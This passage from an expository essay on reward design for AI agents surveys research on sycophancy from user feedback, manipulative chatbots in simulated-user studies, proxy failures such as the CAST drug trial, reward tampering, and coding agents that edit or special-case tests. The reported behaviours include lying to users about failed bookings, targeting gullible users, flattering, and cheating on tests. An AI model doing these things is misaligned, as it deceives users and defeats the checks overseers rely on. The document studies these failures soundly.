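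Health agents have the least room to experiment. Gazi and colleagues warn that too many suggestions can burden people or lead them to ignore or remove the app, after which the agent gets no more rewards to learn from. The HeartSteps researchers therefore studied the results of randomised suggestions before letting an algorithm learn during a trial. A simulator built from earlier participants can rule out some bad algorithms in advance, but new participants may respond differently. The fitness assistant may need 288 days to compare two kinds of advice reliably, but its user could lose patience in the first week.

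## Rewards that come from people's reactions

A fitness assistant can observe a user's reactions long before the user's resting heart rate changes. Silver and Sutton accept such reactions as rewards because people are part of the agent's environment. They add in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, which includes its interactions with people. But an agent can persuade a person to give a different report, and it can't change a thermometer reading that way.

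### Two ways to change a report

Suppose a user rates a headache from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward is the fall in that rating. The assistant's action can reach the rating by two causal paths:

Experience path: action → pain → rating

Influence path: action → beliefs, mood or standards → rating

If the assistant suggests lying down in a dark room, the headache may ease and the pain rating may fall from 7 to 4. If it instead remarks that most people reserve ratings above 5 for injuries that need hospital treatment, the rating may also fall from 7 to 4, with the pain unchanged. The reward is 3 in both cases, but the pain decreased only in the first. The remark can also be reassuring, which sometimes makes a headache hurt less, and then the lower rating is accurate.

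Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write a person's feedback as

r = R* + b + ε,

where R* is the true value of the action, b is a systematic bias and ε is random error. Averaging many ratings removes ε but leaves b. Suppose flattery earns 0.2 more feedback per conversation than useful advice, but is worth 0.5 less to the user. An agent that learns well from the feedback will settle on flattery and lose about 0.5 in every conversation from then on. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the total loss grows in this way for any method that does well on the feedback itself, whenever the best-rated action isn't the best one.

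Their remedy is to occasionally check raters' answers against facts that don't depend on opinion, and to give more weight to the raters who agree with those facts. They prove that this can work even when 80% of raters are adversarial, provided the honest raters match the facts better on average. A developer could use this method for claims about televisions, but not for a user's report of a headache, because there is no independent fact to compare it with.

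### What different signals record

Silver and Sutton list likes, sales, visits, income, and pleasure or pain as possible rewards. These signals measure different things, and an agent could raise any of them without helping anyone.

| Signal | Example | What it records | How an agent could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | A heart or thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply | How the reply struck the reader | Flatter the reader |
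| Choice | Buying a television or accepting a line of code | What the person expected to get | Make false claims |
| Later report | A rating three months into a training plan | How the person now judges the result | Lower the person's standards |
| Later fact | Whether the buyer kept the television | An event in the person's life | Make returns difficult |

A reward based on a buyer's choice is grounded in the decision to buy, but that decision still depends on the buyer's prediction of how useful the television will be. Feedback collected later can reflect more of the consequences. In the simulated shop, for example, buyers became less satisfied with the misleading chatbot once they learned what they had bought. But later feedback is rarer and harder to trace to one action, so companies have mostly trained on immediate reactions and choices.

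### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions, which users add to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. The odds of staying were 8% higher for users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of their first-day replies, and 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up.

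That is a correlation across users, adjusted for factors such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. People who enjoy chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often, so the result doesn't show that getting a heart from a user makes that user come back.

The team fitted a reward model to a million replies, some with hearts and some without, and used it to predict the probability that a new reply would get one. The reward in training was therefore a predicted reaction rather than a real one. The predictions were good on average, with a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores and changes in the rate of hearts from real users across ten versions of the chatbot. However, the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

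Han and colleagues combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. They tried three weights for the hearts reward and gave each resulting chatbot at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
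| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. A heart on a farewell may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to score the farewell itself highly. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

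The experiment shows that developers can get more positive reactions from real users by training a model on those reactions. It can't show whether the increase came from better conversations or a warmer tone. Han and colleagues leave training on retention or trust to future work.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

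OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

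Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A chatbot that has learned to please people should do well on all of these, so the trial had little chance of revealing the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It went ahead because of the users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

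OpenAI's two accounts don't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so it is hard to say how much of the change the ratings caused. Other evidence suggests that much sycophancy arises earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of the four increases were in one model, OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test.

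Those models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from live ratings by their own users, so the study doesn't rule out the thumbs data as a cause. A theoretical result suggests how both accounts could be right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that optimising a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies that the model already produces. Suppose 30% of a model's replies flatter the user. Training will make flattery more common if 60% of the highest-scoring replies are flattering, and rarer if only 10% are. Flattery can therefore begin in the example answers and then spread through training on thumbs ratings.

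Experiments with people confirm that ratings can reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot, and randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

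These ratings may be honest reports of enjoyment, but they are a poor measure of how good the advice is. The flattery that raised the ratings also made people surer of themselves, and so less likely to notice a fault in the advice.

### Simulated users and voters

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to manipulate real people, so the more extreme experiments use simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. The same Llama model simulated most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini simulated those in one set of tasks.

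In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A user who believes this gives a sincere good rating despite having no ticket. The chatbot also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the weather was right for New York. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

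In another task, users were tempted by things like drugs or violence. In one version, only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement, and those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users would also hide this kind of harm, because the other 98% received appropriate advice.

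The researchers wrote the instructions that made those users exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many such people exist. It shows what training can do if they exist and the agent can recognise them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its replies, and so can't tailor its behaviour to one of them. A chatbot that learns from its own users often knows a good deal about the person rating its replies.

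El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two messages, and training favoured the message that most of them chose. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

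| Messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

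One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the social media task, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell on the same task.

The results don't establish that dishonesty won the audience over. After a simpler form of training, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose to 1.43%, but the trained model beat the original only 50.08% of the time. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, though they were only saying which description would make them more likely to buy, and nobody bought anything. The experiment still shows that gains with a simulated audience can carry over to people.

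### Accepted suggestions in a code editor

The code editor Cursor provides a more encouraging case. Its Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on these choices. In a simplified form, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

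0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 30, so unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

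Several features of the task probably helped. The programmer can read the whole suggestion before accepting it, and can usually judge a few lines of code well. If the code is wrong, they may find out within minutes. The model can't flatter or argue with them, because its only action is to propose an edit. Programmers also make these choices very often, with Cursor handling over 400 million requests a day. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Cursor needed two hours or less to release a new version and collect data from it. The reward could therefore come from what people did with the current model's suggestions, whereas Meta's came from predicted hearts.

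Still, acceptance was both the training target and the measure of success, so the figures don't show that people wrote better programs. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub originally designed its own assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that people accept and then keep, which measures what they do after accepting a suggestion. Cursor's full reward also takes the size of a suggestion into account.

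Cursor has since used live responses to train Composer, an agent that takes on larger coding tasks and converses with the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, edits that stayed in the program rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The engineers had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing dropped steeply until the engineers changed the reward.

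The Composer team argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. But their objections help only when they can tell that something has gone wrong. The argument is plausible for programmers, who can see when their code doesn't run, although the engineers found the excessive questions through their own monitoring. Users' reactions didn't protect OpenAI, because its trial users liked the sycophantic model.

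### When the person changes

If an agent lies about a booking, the traveller's later report can expose the lie, because the traveller finds out at the airport. Later reports work less well when the agent has changed how the person judges the outcome.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to judgements and actions that weren't really their own. They rated fewer than one in a thousand as having a severe risk of distorting beliefs, which was the most common severe risk. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

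The study also found a small number of cases in which the harm seemed to have happened. In about 50, people had sent messages that the assistant had written or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories. A follow-up question would have produced a bad rating from many of the people who sent messages, but quite possibly a good one from the believers. (The researchers could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation, so there may have been more.)

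The believers' reports depend on factual errors, which evidence might correct. The problem is harder when the user makes no factual error. For example, a user wants to run 10 kilometres but makes slow progress. Over a year, the assistant praises every short stroll until she stops caring about running. She then rates her fitness 9 out of 10, though she would have rated it 3 by her original standards. The assistant has raised her rating by changing what she wants, and she is neither lying nor mistaken about how far she can run.

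*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this by replacing the single reward function with a family, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's present preferences, beliefs and emotions, and s and s′ are the states before and after action a. The agent's actions can change θ to θ′, so the same event can have two values. In the example, R_θ gives 3 and R_θ′ gives 9, and no measurement of the user's running can show which number the assistant should maximise.

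If the reward is based on people's later preferences, the assistant gains by making people easy to satisfy. If it is based on their original preferences, the assistant may gain by holding someone to a goal they have good reason to drop. For example, it might keep a runner with a bad knee committed to running after they have come to love swimming. The paper compares eight ways of defining the objective and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

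Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the runner's new judgement is true to her own deeper values. This test allows for changes of mind based on accurate information, and it doesn't treat all deference to an adviser as harmful. But a thumbs-up doesn't record whether a judgement is authentic, and someone who has changed gradually may not be able to tell. An assistant also can't just avoid changing what people want, because sometimes they came for that change. A student who asks for help passing a Spanish exam may end up loving Spanish poetry, and a reward fixed by their original wish to pass would give the tutor no credit for it.

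## How a measured quantity comes apart from the goal

A reward based on a step counter avoids the problem of influenced reports, because the count doesn't depend on what the user says. But the count may leave out something the user needs, or it may stop reflecting fitness once an assistant works to raise it. In both cases, every reading is accurate and the reward is fully grounded in the user's steps. The assistant may also find a way to make the counter give false readings.

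### When something that matters goes unmeasured

Suppose a user divides ten free hours a week between exercise (a) and rest (b), and the benefit to their health is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The assistant's reward is a, the hours of exercise.

| Exercise (a) | Rest (b) | Reward | Goal (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
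| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The user starts with little exercise, so a bit more of it is worth about twice as much as the resting time it replaces, and the assistant helps by encouraging it. At five hours each, a bit more of either is worth the same. After that, the user loses more than they gain by moving time from rest to exercise, but the reward keeps rising. At eight hours of exercise the user is no better off than at the start, and at ten they are worse off than they would have been without the assistant.

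*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several quantities and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can't raise every quantity forever, and each quantity has a lowest possible value. The paper proves that if the agent reaches a final state, every quantity missing from the reward will be at its lowest value. Otherwise, the agent could trade a little of a missing quantity for more of a rewarded one and increase its reward, so it would not have finished.

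The loss is limited in the example because rest can't go below zero hours, so the benefit never drops below 3.16. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one quantity missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, an agent that keeps optimising will eventually push the person below any given level of well-being, whichever quantities the reward includes. If the health benefit were log a + log b, for instance, it would fall without limit as rest approached zero.

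The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward only two of the four. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends up lower than it started whichever two they reward. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the loss comes, so a weak agent, or one that stops early, may only increase the total value.

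A reward can also address the right goal but specify it badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. Some weighted the right quantities wrongly, some used the wrong quantity to represent an idea, and some measured only part of the situation, like a step counter worn only on weekdays. In some cases the agent's behaviour suddenly got worse as the researchers made the model larger, so a reward that works with today's agent may fail with a more capable one.

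### When the link between proxy and goal breaks

Some proxies predict the goal well until people act on them. Medicine has well-documented cases, because clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint in place of an outcome, such as death, that may take years to observe. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, give tumour shrinkage, cholesterol and blood pressure as examples. They say that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome that matters to patients.

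The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested one such surrogate. Many people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats. The trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing them saved lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. The drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only people in whom a drug had already improved the measured quantity.

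Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch, a medical digest, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about five extra deaths for every hundred people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused two-thirds of all the deaths. A second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on the drug, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

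A doctor who judged the drugs by the heart monitor would have seen them work in patient after patient. Medical statisticians have a condition that rules out this kind of mistake. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

which means that once you know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. If that had been true in CAST, and fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk, fewer of the treated patients would have died. More of them died, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not capture.

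A fitness assistant could make the same mistake with resting heart rate by persuading its user to ask a doctor for beta blockers, which slow the heart. The user's heart rate would fall, but they would be no fitter. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a measure often predicts how individual patients will do, but less often predicts the effect of a treatment. An agent needs a measure that predicts the effects of its actions, but data on untreated people can only show whether the measure predicts how individuals will do.

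CAST is an extreme case. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors have applied its results too widely, since the patients had recently had heart attacks and few had received procedures to restore blood flow. That argument concerns who can safely take flecainide, and it doesn't show that the surrogate was a reliable measure of benefit. Milder failures seem to be common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40%. It also describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. In a later trial that followed 4,447 people for six years, the drug did not reduce cardiovascular risk, and more of those taking it were hospitalized with heart failure.

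The evidence from cancer drugs is weaker. American regulators can approve them early based on a surrogate and require a confirmatory trial afterwards. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of 102 such trials showed a significant survival benefit. However, some of the others may have been too small or too short to detect one, and a drug can improve patients' lives without extending them.

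### Goodhart's law and the strength of optimisation

The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives its popular version, which is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Premature heartbeats, for instance, were a useful warning sign until doctors began choosing treatments for their effect on the beats.

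CAST compared three drugs, but a learning agent may compare thousands of options. The more options it searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose one training plan in 1,000 produces an enormous number of steps without improving fitness. An agent that considers ten plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan, compared with 63% for an agent that considers 1,000. Either agent will choose the plan if it finds one, because that plan has the highest step count.

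Theorists model the measured quantity as the goal plus an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often each takes extreme values. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, harder optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal. When extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare, the dependence doesn't change the type of result. The paper also gives an example with more frequent extreme errors in which over-optimisation does harm. It's hard to know in advance which case applies, because ordinary data contain few extreme errors.

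Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the problem arises in small simulated worlds. They generated pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and trained agents on mixtures of the two. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the mixture harder. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems, but it shows that the pattern can appear even when nobody has chosen the rewards to produce it.

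Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, positioned by how often it takes each action in each situation, and each reward is a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, moving the policy to increase the proxy usually increases the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face to increase the proxy further, and doing so may lower the true reward.

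Rewarding a useful step towards a goal can also stop that step from leading to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for the step can do this. To adapt its example, suppose an assistant earns 1,000 points when its user finishes a marathon and 50 points for each day the user is ready to run one. After a race, the user needs 100 days to recover and get ready again. Racing at every opportunity earns about 10 points a day, while staying ready and never racing earns 50. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep putting off the races that readiness used to lead to.

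### When the agent interferes with the measurement

A measurement reaches the agent through a chain of causes:

action → state of the world → sensor reading → reward function → reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by replacing the scoring program with one that always returns the maximum. It can also tamper with the function's input, as the fitness assistant would if it got its user to strap the watch to a dog. Flattering a user into giving a higher rating is similar, except that the agent influences a person instead of a sensor. The assistant that pushes its user to do ten hours of exercise exploits a badly chosen reward without tampering with anything.

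The delusion box is the extreme case of tampering with the input. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed it in 2011 as an imaginary device that lets an agent control what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the box as a function d that changes the environment's observation oₑ into d(oₑ) before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau argued, without complete proofs, that agents built to maximise reward, reach a goal or make accurate predictions would all choose to use the box. An agent built to gain knowledge would not consistently do so, because the box hides the world from it.

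*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to the reward, writing

r = d(ř),

where ř is the reward that the agent has really earned and r is the number it receives. If the agent has altered its sensor so that d always returns 1, then r is 1 whatever the user does. By the counterfactual test, such a reward is no longer grounded in the user's steps, because a different response from the world would produce the same number. Tampering therefore destroys the grounding, whereas an omitted quantity or a broken link leaves it intact.

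An agent has an incentive to tamper whenever it can and doing so would raise its reward, even if it has no wish to deceive. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give the hypothetical example of a surveillance system that disables its own cameras because it is rewarded for seeing less crime. They also point out that observations can mislead without any tampering. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might look only at the clean part of the room.

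Designers can remove the incentive to change the reward function by making the agent judge its plans with its current one. A plan to install a more generous function then scores badly, because the user would still be sitting down. This doesn't remove the incentive to falsify observations. The current function depends only on sensor data, so a plan to put the watch on a dog would get full marks. Everitt and Hutter consider such corruption harder to address because it happens earlier in the chain that produces the reward, in a part the agent doesn't observe.

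Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of the raw readings. An agent that arranged for the dog to wear the watch presumably believes that the user is on the sofa. The method works only if the reward function can decode those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

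When Everitt and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper in any serious way. Coding agents now often have that ability because they can edit the files that contain their own tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when they can't complete a task honestly. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

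On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve real software projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong result, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some agents tampered with the measurement by editing the tests. Others left the tests intact but wrote code that treated the test cases as exceptions, so passing no longer showed that the code worked.

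Instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person. This option reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

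Impossible tasks put unusual pressure on an agent to cheat, since it can't pass any other way. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made cheating optional. It gave seven agents three kinds of data-analysis task, each with a shortcut that raises a public score but fails on held-out data. In one task, many rows come from the same source, so an agent can look up each source's average instead of learning the general pattern. The lookup is useless on the held-out data because every source there is new.

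Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%, although many of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for the best score, so an agent that took the shortcut was arguably doing what it had been told. In the other half, the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as hacking.

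The third kind of task used random labels, so the correct conclusion was that there was nothing to find. Agents hacked 16.3% of the time on this task, compared with 82.5% on the lookup task. The difference suggests that the rate of hacking depends heavily on how easy and rewarding the shortcut is. The best models have improved since both benchmarks, so these rates may not hold for current models.

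Agents that install software behave similarly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that when a program needed a missing component, agents sometimes created a substitute so that the tests would pass. Telling them not to do this made it less frequent but didn't stop it.

Code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts only confirmed cheating. It measures this as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a share of all attempts would make a model that never passed those tests look honest.

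Tests can also miss how an agent reached its result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that test-based rewards usually depend only on the final state of the code. Two agents that submit the same working program get the same reward, even if one found the bug itself and the other looked up the published fix. The user may be equally happy with both, but the second agent has learned from training to look for answers instead of working them out.

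### What learning to cheat does to a model

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic trained models in some of its real training environments, and those that discovered reward hacks, or ways to cheat on coding tasks, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers outside the company had no access to the models' weights or the details of their training.

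Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. They built coding tasks with three known flaws. In one version, they described the flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to exploit them, but all four models still learned to exploit them in most training settings. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the flaws. Only the two Olmo models then learned to exploit them.

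The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but its average across all six tests was 12.8%. When the prompt described the flaws, the worst runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4%. Two of the models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before they had any chance to cheat, so some of the effect came from the text. Given these results, training on flawed tests is likely to teach a model to exploit them. Whether the model then misbehaves in other ways seems to depend on the model and how developers train it.

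### Which remedies address which failures

Designers can add a signal for an omitted quantity, but the reward has to combine the signals sensibly. If the assistant's reward were the hours of exercise plus the hours of rest, every split would score 10 and the assistant would have no reason to prefer one. If an hour of exercise counted even slightly more than an hour of rest, it would go back to ten hours of exercise. The reward has to account for diminishing returns, as √a + √b does, or require a minimum amount of rest. Even then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies if anything else that matters is missing from the reward.

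Extra signals can also expose a broken link or a corrupted sensor. Recording deaths as well as heartbeats revealed the harm in CAST, and a gym's attendance record might reveal that the user's dog did the recorded walking. But an agent that can alter one record may be able to alter several, so the extra signals need to be ones it can't change.

A held-out measurement is one that the reward never uses. It works well when the rewarded quantity stops tracking the goal, because the agent has had no chance to optimise the held-out measurement. It can also prevent some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks, but agents could still cheat by writing code that handled the specific test cases separately.

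A held-out measurement helps with an omitted quantity only if it measures that quantity. For example, developers who set aside a tenth of the step counts would not learn from them that the user was sleeping badly. A held-out measurement also loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version of the agent scores best on it, because they are then optimising it themselves. It can also require many subjects, as in CAST, which needed about 1,500 patients to show that two drugs were killing people.

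Limiting optimisation works best when the goal and the reward diverge gradually. An assistant that stopped at five hours of exercise would leave its user as well off as possible, but the reward keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues developed a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss disappears if the agent leaves every omitted quantity unchanged, but they acknowledge that this is difficult when nobody can list those quantities.

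In CAST, the drugs did harm at the doses that suppressed the extra beats, so restraint would not have saved the patients. Restraint can make tampering less likely, since an agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find a way to tamper. But when Golechha and colleagues penalized models for moving away from the original model, most of the penalty strengths they tried didn't stop the models from learning to cheat. Keeping the sensor and the record where the agent can't change them is a more direct safeguard. A software company can do that by storing its tests on a separate machine, but a fitness company can't control who wears the watch.

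## Learning the reward from user feedback in two levels

An assistant that pushes its user towards ten hours of exercise will keep doing so until someone changes its reward. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's feedback to change it. The user would only need to know whether they are happy with how things are going, not which measurement is missing or badly weighted.

### The proposal step by step

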